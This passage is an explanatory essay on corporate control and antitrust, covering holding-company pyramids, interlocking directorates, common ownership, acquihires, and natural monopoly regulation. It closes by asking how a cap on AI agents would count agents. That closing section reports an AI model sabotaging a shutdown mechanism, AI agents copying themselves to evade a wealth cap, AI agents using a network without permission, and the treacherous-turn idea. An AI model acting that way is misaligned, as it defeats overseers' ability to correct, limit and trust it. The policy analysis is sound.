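New Jersey began to let its corporations own shares in other companies, and earned large sums in fees and taxes from the businesses that moved there. In 1899 the Standard group made its New Jersey company the holding company for the rest. Competitors who had needed an agreement to fix prices were now subsidiaries of a single corporation, which seemed to put them beyond section 1 of the Sherman Act. The Supreme Court partly closed this gap in 1904 when it ruled 5–4 against Northern Securities, a holding company that J. P. Morgan and others had formed to control two competing railroads.

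### Controlling $100 million with $7 million

A holding company can own another holding company, which makes control much cheaper. Suppose a power company's shares are worth $100 million, and 51% of the votes are enough to run it. A founder could buy that 51% directly for $51 million. Or he could put three holding companies between himself and the power company, each with 51% of the company below as its only asset, and sell the other 49% of each holding company to the public. Control would then cost him about $6.8 million.

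| Company | Value of all its shares | Value of the controlling 51% |
|---|---|---|
| Power company | $100 million | $51.0 million |
| Lowest holding company | $51.0 million | $26.0 million |
| Middle holding company | $26.0 million | $13.3 million |
| Top holding company | $13.3 million | $6.8 million |

The founder's stake is 0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51, or about 7% of the power company's equity, yet he chooses the directors at every level. His small stake gives him a reason to misuse that control, because if he moves $1 million from the power company to a firm he owns outright, he gains $1 million and bears only about $68,000 of the loss.

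Bonds carry no votes, so borrowing reduces the founder's cost further. If each holding company raised half its money from bonds, he would need only about $850,000. But the pyramid would then be fragile, because a 20% fall in the power company's shares would leave the top holding company with assets of $0.7 million and debts of $1.7 million.

Samuel Insull built the best-known American pyramid around Chicago's electricity supply. One of his companies held stock in four large utility companies, and below them were what Novel Investor's *Toppling of the Insull Pyramid Scheme* describes as operating companies "within holding companies within holding companies". Insull still lacked complete control, so in October 1929 he formed another company at the top, the Corporation Securities Company of Chicago. The stock market crashed that month. He then borrowed heavily to buy out Cyrus Eaton, an investor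 who had been buying shares in the group, and pledged the top companies' shares to the banks. Share prices kept falling, and both top companies failed in 1932. The power plants kept running, but investors in the upper layers lost nearly everything.

*Corporate Pyramid Fable* points out that historians of American pyramids mostly studied Insull and the Van Sweringen brothers, who controlled railroads. *The great pyramids of America* (Kandel, Kosenko and colleagues, 2019) assembled new data and found pyramids throughout the American economy of the 1930s. Pyramids are still common in most of the world but have almost disappeared from the United States, where Congress broke up the utility pyramids after 1935.

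### Shared directors

Companies with no common owner can still coordinate if the same people sit on their boards. In 1913 a House committee reported that J. P. Morgan's bank and its closest allies held 341 directorships in 112 companies. The next year Congress passed section 8 of the Clayton Act, which bans interlocking directorates between competitors. Nobody may be a director or officer of two competing corporations if each has more than about $54 million in capital and they have more than a small amount of competing sales. The government doesn't have to show that the shared director did any harm.

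Section 8 of the Clayton Act generally bars one person from serving as a director or officer of two competing companies, but rivals can still be connected through boards in several ways. The chief executives of two rival carmakers may both sit on the board of a steel company and meet there every month. An investor can appoint one employee to the first carmaker's board and a different employee to the second's. The antitrust agencies argue that the investor then counts as the shared director, but few courts have ruled on this. A company can also send an observer, who attends board meetings without voting.

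A director who breaks the rule usually just resigns, since section 8 carries no fine. The agencies rarely enforced it for decades, but they have taken more interest in technology companies. During an FTC inquiry in 2009, Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, left Apple's board, and Arthur Levinson, a director of both companies, left Google's. In October 2022 seven directors resigned from the boards of five companies after the Justice Department objected. A year later the FTC applied the section to a partnership for the first time, rejecting the idea that it covered only corporations.

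AI companies have had similar connections. Reid Hoffman was a director of both Microsoft and OpenAI until he left OpenAI's board in March 2023, and he also co-founded Inflection, which made a rival chatbot. Microsoft later obtained an observer seat on OpenAI's board, then gave it up in July 2024 while regulators were examining the partnership. In January 2025 the FTC and the Justice Department told the court hearing Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI that using observers does not necessarily avoid section 8. Microsoft also had much stronger connections to OpenAI than that seat, and owned about 27% of the company after its restructuring in October 2025.

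### Common ownership

Common ownership means the same investors hold stakes in competing firms. Rockefeller's quarter share in every Standard Oil successor was an extreme case. Today large fund managers, led by BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, hold smaller stakes in nearly every big American company on behalf of millions of savers.

The ordinary HHI takes no account of this. The modified index, or MHHI, adds a term for how much each firm's managers care about their rival's profits. With two firms it is:

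MHHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₁s₂(w₁₂ + w₂₁)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the market shares, and w₁₂ is the value that firm 1's managers place on a dollar of firm 2's profit, if a dollar of their own profit counts as 1. The index assumes that managers serve their shareholders in proportion to each one's influence:

w₁₂ = Σ(γᵢ₁ × βᵢ₂) ÷ Σ(γᵢ₁ × βᵢ₁)

For each investor i, β is their share of a firm's profits and γ is their share of control over it. Swapping the two firms in the same formula gives w₂₁.

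Suppose two airlines each have half of the passengers on a route, so the ordinary index is 5,000. A fund owns 20% of both airlines, a different founder owns the other 80% of each, and control matches share ownership. Each airline then values a dollar of its rival's profit as much as about 6 cents of its own (0.04 ÷ 0.68), and the modified index is about 5,290. If thousands of small investors own the 80% instead, none of them has noticeable influence, so only the fund's interests count in the formula. Each airline then values its rival's profit as much as its own, and the modified index rises to 10,000, the same as for a monopoly.

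The fund behaves the same way in both cases. The second figure depends entirely on the assumption that managers will do what a 20% shareholder would like if no other shareholder is large enough to object.

The economists José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu used this index to study American air fares from 2001 to 2014. They followed individual routes as the airlines' shareholders changed, and estimated that common ownership made fares 3 to 7% higher. As a further test, they studied BlackRock's 2009 purchase of another fund manager, Barclays Global Investors, which increased common ownership on some routes more than others for reasons that had little to do with air travel. Fares rose more on the routes where common ownership increased more.

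Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone re-examined the result and came to the opposite conclusion. The common-ownership part of the index contains market shares as well as shareholdings, and market shares and fares change together for many reasons unrelated to common ownership. They found that the link with prices came from the market shares. They also objected to how the original study treated airlines in bankruptcy, whose shareholders have little control. Azar and his colleagues have defended their method. Matthew Backus, Christopher Conlon and Michael Sinkinson studied breakfast cereal and found that a model of ordinary competition fitted prices better than one in which firms cared about their common owners.

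Critics also question how an index fund could raise fares at all. Suppose higher fares add $1 billion to the value of the airlines, and a fund manager's clients own 7% of them. The clients gain $70 million, but a manager who charges 0.1% a year earns only another $70,000 a year, which seems too little to justify risking an antitrust suit. Supporters of the theory answer that common ownership can raise fares without a plot. Miguel Antón and colleagues found that where common ownership is higher, executives' pay depends less on their own company's performance, which gives them less reason to start a price war.

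Large funds can influence boards when they try. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Vanguard Settles on ESG* (2026) notes that scholars consider votes against directors unusually effective and credit the three big managers with increasing the number of women on boards. But that campaign was public, so it is weak evidence that the same managers quietly discourage airlines from cutting fares. The airline result is too contested to support a strict limit on index funds, such as the cap proposed by Eric Posner, Fiona Scott Morton and Glen Weyl, which would hold most investors to 1% of any concentrated industry.

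### The coal suit

The most important court case on common ownership began in November 2024, when Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that the three firms had used their stakes in competing coal producers to cut output and raise prices. Two more states joined later.

In August 2025 a federal judge in Texas let the main claims proceed. Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc* explains that he relied partly on the managers' membership of climate groups and their votes against coal company directors. Section 7 of the Clayton Act exempts investors who hold shares solely for investment, but he found that the managers did not qualify at that stage. A judge must assume at that stage that the states' factual claims are true, but the claim about output looks doubtful. S&P Global (2025) reports that broader economic and logistical forces seem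 to have limited coal production, and BlackRock blames falling demand from power plants.

Vanguard settled in February 2026 without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay $29.5 million, to stop urging companies to cut emissions, and not to influence them by threatening to sell its shares. BlackRock and State Street have kept fighting the case. In May 2026 they were asking the judge to remove claims based on electricity bills, arguing that the link between their investments and those bills involves "multiple intervening markets and countless nonparties", according to Law360's *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc*.

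Vanguard's promises would not address the harm that Azar and his colleagues describe. In their theory, fares can rise because common owners fail to push for competition, while the states complain that the owners pushed too hard. Vanguard keeps its stakes in all the competing producers, although the states originally sought divestiture as one remedy.

### Hiring the staff and leaving the company

The Groq deal follows a pattern that Microsoft set in March 2024. Nearly all of Inflection's 70 or so employees resigned to join Microsoft, which paid what was left of the company $620 million for a licence and $30 million for a promise not to sue. Neither company notified the government. Fridman (2026), in *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger*, calls such deals "reverse acquihires". In an ordinary acquihire, a company buys a start-up mainly for its staff, and the usual merger rules apply.

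| Date | Companies | Payment | Who moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Microsoft and Inflection | $650 million | Nearly everyone |
| June 2024 | Amazon and Adept | Undisclosed | Founders and almost two-thirds of staff |
| August 2024 | Google and Character AI | $2.7 billion | Founders and 30 employees |
| August 2024 | Amazon and Covariant | $380 million | Founders and about a quarter of staff |
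| June 2025 | Meta and Scale AI | $14 billion, for a 49% stake | Chief executive and some top technical staff |
| July 2025 | Google and Windsurf | $2.4 billion | Several key staff |
| December 2025 | Nvidia and Groq | $17 billion | Founder and several executives |

European authorities were quicker than American ones to call the Inflection deal a merger, but none stopped it. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority reasoned that a team's collective know-how might by itself count as an enterprise, according to Bird & Bird's *When does the hiring of another company's staff require merger control approval*. The authority cleared the deal anyway because it saw no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition. Germany's Bundeskartellamt (2024) found a "de facto takeover", but Inflection had too little business in Germany for the authority to act. The European Commission also thought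 merger rules applied, but lost jurisdiction when the EU's top court ruled in September 2024 that member states could not refer deals they had no power to review themselves.

American officials have mostly investigated and criticized these deals. The FTC opened an inquiry into the Inflection deal in 2024 and had published no findings by May 2026. In *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*, Koenig (2026) reports that the agency's top antitrust official said in March that these deals appear designed solely to avoid reporting. In June the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) that the agency now hears about many of them before they close and is studying whether its tools are sufficient. He added that companies no longer need such workarounds because his agency treats them fairly. Yet by August, Nvidia was planning to license models from another start-up, Poolside,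 for $6 billion and hire more than a hundred of its staff, according to a headline accompanying 许's *规避反垄断审查*.

The agencies can already sue under section 7 or use an FTC rule that lets officials ignore any device companies use to avoid reporting. Canon and Toshiba tested that rule in 2016, when Toshiba sold the voting shares of a medical business to a specially created company for $900 and sold Canon a single nonvoting share for $6 billion. The two eventually paid $5 million to settle the case, less than a tenth of 1% of the price. The consequences for Nvidia may not be much greater. The penalty for failing to file is a little over $50,000 a day, or about $19 million a year, and Reuters reports that the Justice Department would probably not require Nvidia to undo the Groq deal.

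Engineers should be free to leave a start-up for a better-paid job, and treating these deals as mergers could trap them by imposing a waiting period on group departures. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Acquihires and Antitrust* is sceptical of stretching merger law this far. Fridman would separate hiring from acquisition by looking at the price, the number of people who move and whether the buyer takes over the start-up's old business. The payment to the start-up is probably the best sign of an acquisition, because a company that only wants the engineers can pay them directly and has no obvious reason to pay their old employer $620 million for a licence that anyone else could also buy.

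The start-up can still be worth something afterwards. Cognition, another AI company, bought the rest of Windsurf within days of Google's deal. But Inflection gave up its plans for a consumer chatbot and began selling to businesses, so the market lost a competitor much as it would have in a merger.

### Rules that follow control

Every structural limit applies to some legal unit, such as an agreement, a director or a purchase of shares. Companies get around the limit by changing the unit while the same people stay in control, and legislators and courts then try to redefine the unit.

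| Limit | Unit in the rule | Way around it | Counter-rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartel ban | An agreement between separate firms | Put the firms under one holding company | Treat forming the holding company as an illegal combination |
| Section 8 | A director or officer | Send two employees or an observer | Treat the investor who sent them as the director |
| Merger notification | A purchase of shares or assets | License the technology and hire the staff | Judge the deal by its substance |
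| Television cap | Stations with the same owner | Put a licence in another company's name | Count the station as belonging to whoever runs it |

The simplest general rule against such workarounds is consolidation, which treats a parent and the companies it controls as one firm. US merger notification rules apply it when a parent has at least half of a corporation's votes or the right to choose half of its directors. Every company in the 51% pyramid would therefore count as part of the founder's group. Meta's 49% stake in Scale AI is just under that threshold, and its shares carry no votes.

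Treating affiliated companies as one firm can also help them. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire under section 1 of the Sherman Act, because they are a single firm. A corporate group would prefer to be counted as one firm in a cartel investigation and as several firms under a size cap. A legislature could prevent this by defining a firm the same way for both purposes.

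Attribution rules treat some shareholders as owners even when their stakes are too small to give full control. The FCC generally counts anyone with 5% of a broadcaster's votes as an owner. For a chain of companies, it multiplies the percentages at each layer, but counts any holding above half as 100%. A founder with 51% at each of four layers therefore counts as an owner of the bottom company. If he held 40% at each layer instead, the product would be 2.6% and he would not count, although 40% is usually enough to outvote thousands of scattered shareholders.

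The European Union asks whether an investor can exercise "decisive influence" over a company, rather than whether its stake exceeds a fixed percentage. That test could cover the founder with 40%, but companies find it harder to predict because officials have to study how shareholders actually vote. It would not cover an index fund with 7% of every airline, because the fund controls none of them.

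Officials can't apply any of these rules if they don't know who the owners are. Since 2016, Britain has kept a public register of people who hold more than a quarter of a company's shares or votes or otherwise control it. Congress created a confidential American register in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States. The EU's top court ended general public access to European registers in 2022 on privacy grounds. Registers also depend on honest filing. Five cousins who each own 20% of a company may not appear in one unless somebody shows that they act together.

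Taxes can discourage pyramids without anyone having to identify the person at the top. Kandel and colleagues include the taxation of dividends between companies, which rose after 1935, among the reforms that ended the American groups. Under current federal law, a corporation that owns between 20% and 80% of another generally pays about 7% tax on the dividends it receives. After tax at each of the three holding companies in the example, about 80 cents of each dollar in dividends reaches the founder. A parent with at least 80% can avoid the tax, so the founder has a reason to buy out the other shareholders or give up the company.

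## When is a regulated monopoly better than a breakup?

When Congress broke up the utility pyramids after 1935, it left each power company at the bottom with a monopoly on selling electricity in its territory. In most states, a commission set the company's prices. Few people wanted to divide these companies further, because a second set of power lines down every street would have cost a great deal and benefited customers little.

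### One network or two

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve at lower total cost than two or more. Suppose a town has 100 households. A water network costs $100 a year to maintain, and supplying each household costs another $1. One firm can serve the town for $200, or $2 per household. If a court splits the customers equally between two firms and each needs its own network, each firm spends $150, and the total rises to $300, or $3 per household.

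The two firms would also struggle to keep competing. Supplying one more household costs either firm only $1, so each has a reason to undercut any price above that, but at $1 neither can pay for its network. One will probably fail, or the two will merge or fix prices, and the town will have a monopoly again after paying for two sets of pipes.

Joskow (2007), in *Regulation of Natural Monopoly*, gives the general condition, where C(Q) is the cost of producing the quantity Q:

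C(q₁ + q₂) < C(q₁) + C(q₂)

A firm can meet this condition even after it has outgrown its most efficient size. If producing q units costs 1 + q², average cost is lowest at one unit, but a single firm remains cheaper than two up to about 1.4 units.

A breakup raises costs only where it duplicates something. The 1982 Bell decree split local telephone service by region, so no street needed a second set of lines. Duplication also matters less in a larger market. Serving 10,000 households would cost $10,100 with one water company and $10,200 with two. The town still meets the definition of a natural monopoly, but a second network now adds only about 1% to the bill, and a little competition could easily be worth that.

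### The public utility bargain

English common law required innkeepers, carriers and some other trades to serve everyone at reasonable prices. American states returned to this idea in the 1870s, when farmers were complaining about railroads and grain elevators, the warehouses that stored grain on its way east. Nine firms ran Chicago's elevators and agreed on prices among themselves. Illinois capped those prices, and in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877) the Supreme Court upheld the cap, reasoning that the owners had put their property to a use in which the public had an interest. The firms were a cartel and not clearly a natural monopoly, but farmers had no practical way to avoid them.

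Under the bargain that grew out of such cases, a utility gets an exclusive territory and in return must serve everyone there, treat similar customers alike and charge only the prices a commission approves. Investors also get some protection, because a commission could otherwise wait until the company had built its lines, then cut prices to cover only the running costs. Joskow and Schmalensee (2024), in *Cost of Service Regulation of Electricity Distribution Services in the U.S*, explain that since a 1944 Supreme Court decision, regulated prices have had to give a company a reasonable chance to recover its efficient costs and earn a fair return.

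AT&T's president, Theodore Vail, wanted this kind of bargain for the telephone. From 1907 he promoted a single national system led by AT&T, which was buying up its competitors. When the government challenged this under antitrust law, the company settled in 1913 with a letter known as the Kingsbury Commitment. AT&T promised to sell its controlling stake in the telegraph company Western Union and to connect independent telephone companies to its long-distance lines.

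But AT&T's promise to connect independent companies covered only those that did not compete with it. Where two companies served the same town, customers of one still couldn't call customers of the other, and many shops had to rent two telephones. In 1921 Congress decided that local competition was pointless and let AT&T buy its competitors with regulators' approval. AT&T had given up its telegraph business in the settlement but was left free to build a regulated telephone monopoly, which lasted until 1984.

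### Setting the price

A commission usually starts from this formula:

Allowed revenue = operating cost + (permitted return × capital base)

The capital base is roughly what the company has invested in its plant and lines, minus depreciation. Suppose a power company has a capital base of $500 million and operating costs, including the year's depreciation, of $50 million. If the commission permits a return of 8%, the company may collect $90 million, or $90 per customer if it has a million customers.

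The company knows its own costs far better than the commission does. Commissions can refuse to count spending they consider unreasonable, and in 2023 Georgia's refused $3.3 billion of the cost of two nuclear reactors. But commissions vary greatly in their ability to check a company's costs. In a survey of 14 states that Joskow and Schmalensee cite, commission staff ranged from 27 people in Vermont to 1,218 in California, and most commissions oversee several industries.

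The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson pointed out another problem in 1962. If the permitted return is higher than what the company pays for capital, it profits from every extra dollar it invests. Suppose the company above can raise money at 6% and is considering a $100 million plant that would save $4 million a year in fuel. Financing the plant would cost $6 million a year, so an ordinary firm would not build it. Under the formula, allowed revenue would fall by $4 million for the fuel and rise by $8 million for the plant. Customers would pay $4 million more a year, of which shareholders would gain $2 million and the other $2 million would be wasted.

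Joskow is unimpressed by the tests of this theory and worries more about ordinary slackness. A manager who can pass every cost into the price has little reason to bargain hard with suppliers. The economist Steve Cicala found evidence of both problems in a 2015 study of American power plants. He compared plants in states that had stopped using this formula to set prices for generation with similar plants that remained under it. The deregulated plants cut what they paid for coal by about 12%. When they could meet pollution rules by switching to cleaner coal, they were also less likely to install expensive equipment, which would have added to the capital base.

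The price of gas did not fall in the same way. A commission can look up the public price of gas, but coal contracts are harder to judge. This difference suggests that regulators' lack of information was part of the problem.

### Capture and outdated monopolies

George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit. If a price rise costs a million customers $5 a year each, hardly any will attend a hearing about it, but the company has $5 million a year at stake and will send lawyers. His examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a new major airline to start since 1938. Airlines were never a very convincing example of a natural monopoly, so their passengers bore the costs of regulation without the savings from a shared network.

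Capture can also favour customers. Once a company has sunk its money into pipes, a commission that wants to please voters can hold prices too low to pay for repairs. More generally, Stigler's argument implies that organized groups will compete for the valuable benefits a commission can grant.

An exclusive territory can also outlast the reason for it. Railroads lost much of their cost advantage when trucks arrived in the 1920s, but in 1935 Congress extended regulation to trucking and made it hard for new firms to enter. Until the 1980s, most experts thought generating electricity was a natural monopoly, like carrying it. According to Joskow and Schmalensee, independent producers now generate about 45% of the electricity that American customers use, and commission-regulated utilities generate about 36%.

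### Three repairs

**Price caps.** A commission can cap prices for several years instead of tying them to costs. Britain did this for its telephone company in 1984, letting prices rise each year by inflation minus a set percentage. If our power company cuts its costs by $5 million, it keeps the money until the next review, so its managers have a reason to look for savings. But they can also save by neglecting maintenance. And a commission that doesn't know whether an efficient company needs $80 million or $90 million has to allow about $90 million to be safe, which may give the company $10 million of easy profit.

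Harold Demsetz suggested in 1968 that firms could compete to be the monopolist, with the town giving its water franchise to whichever firm promised the lowest price. With enough honest bidders, the price should fall to about $2, the full cost per household, without a regulatory commission. Oliver Williamson replied that this works badly when the assets last for decades. Nobody can write a contract that covers every change in costs or technology, and the town can't easily replace the winner once it has laid its pipes. In the Oakland cable television franchise he studied, the winner soon asked for easier terms. Joskow thinks bidding suits rubbish collection better, because a losing firm can use its trucks in another town.

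Under **open access**, a regulator controls only the part of an industry that is a natural monopoly and requires its owner to let competitors use it on equal terms. Thirteen states and the District of Columbia let all their electricity customers choose a supplier, while one company still runs the local wires. This exposes much of the industry to competition without duplicating the network. But the wires account for nearly 40% of the average American bill, so a commission still has a lot to regulate. If the owner of the wires also sells electricity, it has the same reason to favour itself that Bell had.

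### Is AI development a natural monopoly?

AI development looks somewhat like the water network, because training a model is expensive but answering one more question with it is cheap. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) add in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* that a popular model collects more data from its users, which can improve it and attract more users. They expect that many kinds of task will support only one or a few foundation models, the large general models on which other companies build products.

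They would act before that happens. Their proposals include regulated prices, equal access to models and cloud computing, common standards that make it easier to switch suppliers, a government-run cloud, and cooperatives owned by users. In *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, Stucke and Ezrachi also argue for acting early, because it is much easier to keep a market open than to reopen it.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that training is cheap compared with the demand for AI. They estimate that training GPT-5 cost perhaps $1 billion and that running OpenAI's models for users costs around $5 billion a year, against expected revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025. By those figures, splitting the same users between two developers with equivalent models would raise the total cost from $6 billion to $7 billion. One developer would still be cheaper, so the paper's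 title is slightly too strong. The training figure also leaves out research and failed experiments, which a second developer would have to pay for too.

Their argument is stronger if it is about what the extra billion buys. Competing developers try different methods, and nobody knows in advance which will work. Competition has also cut prices. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) for o3 and $1.25 for GPT-5, a better model released later in 2025.

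Late entrants can also catch up cheaply. GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train. Less than two years later, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a better model, V3, for just over $5 million, not counting its earlier research. Sitaraman acknowledges in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* that DeepSeek matched or beat the American giants with a fraction of their resources. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of ability halves every eight months, and write that railroads would not have been much of a natural monopoly if the cost of laying track had fallen that fast.

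The market in 2026 mostly supports Goldstein and Salib's argument about models. Anthropic was narrowing OpenAI's lead in revenue even though ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February, which suggests that user data is not decisive. Goldstein and Salib explain that developers now improve models largely by having them practise on problems with checkable answers, which makes users' conversations less valuable. They concede that user data could matter again if models have to learn jobs such as an electrician's in the real world.

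Cheap imitation stops the leading AI companies from charging much for last year's abilities, because customers can use a free model that is several months old. But some customers will pay a lot for the newest abilities. If the best models also speed up the research that produces their successors, a lead of a few months could grow.

Narechania and Sitaraman have a stronger case about chips and cloud computing. A few firms dominate both markets, so a developer that gives its model away still depends on those firms. Goldstein and Salib limit their argument to models and agree that the chip and cloud markets look more concentrated. The two sides therefore disagree less about the facts than their papers' titles suggest.

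Goldstein and Salib disagree with Narechania and Sitaraman more about innovation. Goldstein and Salib rely on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who showed that firms innovate most when they face real competition but can still profit from a new idea for a while. A developer that leads for six months and then loses its advantage to cheap imitators fits that description well. But nobody has measured how much concentration best encourages innovation, and Goldstein and Salib say only that today's level might be close. Narechania and Sitaraman worry instead about innovation by small companies that build on somebody else's model or cloud. The owner of that model or cloud can copy their products or favour its own, and Bell's treatment of the answering machine shows that a monopolist may prefer not to sell an invention.

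Full utility regulation would suit AI models badly. A commission would have to decide whether a training run was reasonable before anyone knew what the model could do, and the model might be out of date before the hearings ended. The rate formula would also reward a developer for adding data centres to its capital base, even though the company's power comes largely from computing. Goldstein and Salib favour regulating AI for safety, but they treat that as a separate problem from market power.

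Open access to chips and cloud computing is more promising, because a commission can measure an hour of computing more easily than the quality of a model. Narechania and Sitaraman would require cloud companies to publish uniform prices and serve every customer. Such a rule would need an exception for dangerous customers, and whoever granted the exceptions would gain some of the power the rule was meant to take away. A regulator would also have to decide whether Google serves its own laboratory or Anthropic first when chips are scarce, since equal prices don't settle that.

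## What would a limit on one AI agent have to count?

If a regulator tells Google to share its chips, it is clear which company has to obey. It is less clear what a limit on an AI agent would apply to, because "one agent" could mean a model, a single running copy of that model, a group of copies, or several different models working together.

Suppose a law lets each AI agent hold no more than $1 million, and a trading agent called Magpie reaches the limit and makes 49 copies of itself. Each copy opens an account and earns another $1 million. Magpie and its copies now hold $50 million, which is lawful if each counts as a separate agent but $49 million over the limit if they all count as one.

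Mergers raise a similar problem. Two agents with $600,000 each are within the limit, but if they merge, they may become one agent with $1.2 million.

### Five ways to count

Lawmakers could group copies by their weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or by several other features.

| Copies count as one agent if they share | What the rule catches | What escapes | What it wrongly lumps together |
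|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | All fifty Magpies | Copies with slightly altered weights; teams of different models | Strangers' agents that run on the same model |
| An owner | All of one person's agents, whatever models they use | Agents held in friends' names; a stolen copy with no owner | A hospital's billing agent and its scheduling agent |
| A goal | Any group that works as one | Agents that hide their goals | Rivals whose instructions look the same |
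| Credentials | Everything that acts under one digital key | An agent that obtains fifty keys | Customers of a service that uses one key for them all |
| Hardware | Copies in one data centre | Copies spread across several cloud companies | Strangers who rent the same machines |

Counting by weights works badly for popular models. If Magpie runs on a free model that 10,000 people also use for shopping, and each shopper's agent has $200 to spend, the limit would add their $2 million to Magpie's total. Magpie could also avoid the limit by retraining each copy slightly, so that the weights no longer match exactly. In *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Beckmann and Butlin consider the view that an AI mind is a persona, a set of character traits that a model can show in many conversations. On that view, one model could have several minds.

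If a cap counts agents by owner, it groups together agents that may have nothing to do with each other. Whether that is a mistake depends on the purpose of the cap. If lawmakers are worried about the power of an owner, such as a hospital, they should count all its agents together. The cap would then limit people and companies more than agents, and lawmakers could borrow the attribution rules that already apply to shareholders.

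Counting agents by goal tracks the danger most closely, since fifty copies that want the same thing can act like one agent with their combined $50 million. But two agents with identical instructions may be rivals if each is trying to make its own owner rich. Philosophers call such a goal indexical, because what satisfies it depends on who has it. Arbel and colleagues give the example of a person who wants to climb Kilimanjaro and is not satisfied when a friend does it.

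There is a little evidence on whether models treat their copies as themselves. Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers added that the computer held the only copy of the model, which would never run again, resistance rose among the models that had already resisted. Arbel and colleagues think this suggests that some models care about their copies. But the added sentence also made shutdown sound more final, which alone might explain the increase.

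Asking AI agents what counts as one agent would not settle the matter, because their answers may depend on what their developers told them. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) describes research that distinguishes six coherent ways for an AI system to understand itself, including as its weights, as a single running instance and as a character. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) cites experiments by Douglas and colleagues in which different framings of identity changed how models behaved and described themselves.

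### Which human, and which agent?

Arbel and colleagues begin with a story set in 2030, in which a user asks Claude to speed up a home internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult models from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because one of these systems used a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents involved no longer exist.

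Investigators need two kinds of identification. Thin identity connects an agent's act to a responsible human, much as banks must know who their customers are. Thick identity sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a fine affects the unit that misbehaved.

The paper explains thick identity with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Suppose people always blame Anna for what Betty does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. Now suppose both twins are happy whenever either one succeeds. Anna can take the blame and give her money to Betty before a court seizes it. The law should treat the indifferent twins as two agents and the cooperative twins as one.

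A cap can go wrong in the same two ways. If the law counts the cooperative twins separately, they can hold $2 million between them. If it counts the indifferent twins as one, Anna's savings use up Betty's allowance.

### How an A-corp would work

Arbel and colleagues propose a legal entity, the A-corp, so that no one would need to look inside the AI agents. The law would recognise the A-corp and nothing smaller. Its human owners would have to disclose their names and, like shareholders, would normally risk only the money they had put in.

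An AI system would run the A-corp with a master key, a secret digital code. Any system with that key could spend the A-corp's money, sign its contracts and settle its lawsuits. It could also issue tokens with narrower powers. One copy of Claude might get a token to inspect network settings, and another might get a token to spend up to $100.

A public registry would list each A-corp's owners and the public codes that match its secret keys. A bank could then check a token in well under a second, much as a browser checks that a website is genuine. If the copy with the $100 token tried to spend $101, the payment would fail. Each payment would also leave a record, so investigators could trace it through the tokens to the master key and the human owner.

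Anything done with an A-corp's credentials would count as the A-corp's own act. An ordinary company can sometimes argue that an employee acted outside the job, but an A-corp could not blame a rogue sub-agent, because the law would not recognise one.

This would solve part of the Magpie problem. Fifty copies inside one A-corp share its assets, so copying does not raise the limit. An open merger between two A-corps would also leave a record. But two A-corps could secretly share their keys, since a key is only information.

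### Would each agent keep to one A-corp?

Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to enforce their own boundaries. AI systems would hold the money and computing power they need through A-corps. A system that shared its master key with a system with different goals could lose all of these assets and could not sue to get them back, so it would share full control only with systems it trusted.

Suppose one copy of Claude wants to book a flight to Istanbul, another wants to book one to Copenhagen, and the Istanbul copy holds the key to the A-corp. It might let the other copy compare car services to the airport but not buy tickets, and could give it some of the A-corp's computing power in return. A-corps that shared control carelessly would waste their assets on internal fights and run out of money. Those that survived would each pursue a coherent set of goals.

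Under this argument, each A-corp has a reason to stick to one set of goals, but AIs that share the same goals could still run many A-corps. Magpie's fifty copies trust each other, so they could run fifty A-corps with $1 million each. Like the cooperative twins, they could then move money out of any A-corp that was about to lose a lawsuit.

The paper responds in a footnote that each new A-corp would cost something to register and fund, and that splitting up would interfere with the work. It notes that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But AT&T has no size cap to escape by doing so. If registration cost $500, registering fifty A-corps would cost Magpie $25,000, or 0.05% of what it could then hold.

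Human owners set up more companies when the law gives them a reason to. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), which Arbel and colleagues cite on the limits of owners' liability, a New York taxi owner had split his cabs among ten corporations, two cabs to each. A pedestrian hit by one of the cabs could collect little from the corporation that owned it. New York's highest court held that the arrangement alone did not make the owner personally liable.

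Human ownership also weakens an AI system's incentive to guard an A-corp's money, because the owner could take all of it out as dividends, as the paper concedes. The paper suggests that a sensible owner might let the AI systems spend some of the profits on their own goals, as a kind of salary. Without that salary, the systems would have less to lose from a fine.

Lawmakers could respond by counting A-corps together when they have the same owner or when one controls another. Under the proposal, an A-corp could receive tokens from other A-corps, so one could control many others, much as a holding company does. Because tokens leave a record, a regulator might find this kind of control easier to trace than a chain of shareholdings.

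### A limit that grows with good behaviour

Arbel and colleagues also mention that voters could tie an A-corp's permitted size to its record of trustworthiness, but they don't work out the details. If a new A-corp could hold $100,000 and the limit doubled after each year without a violation, it could hold about $102 million after ten years with no violations.

Such a rule would keep untested A-corps small. But an agent could behave well only until it was powerful enough to get away with misbehaving, which AI safety researchers call a treacherous turn. The paper argues that authorities can see and confiscate an A-corp's assets, and that other A-corps would help stop a rogue one because they profit from an orderly market. These safeguards are more reassuring for an A-corp with $100,000 than for one with $102 million.

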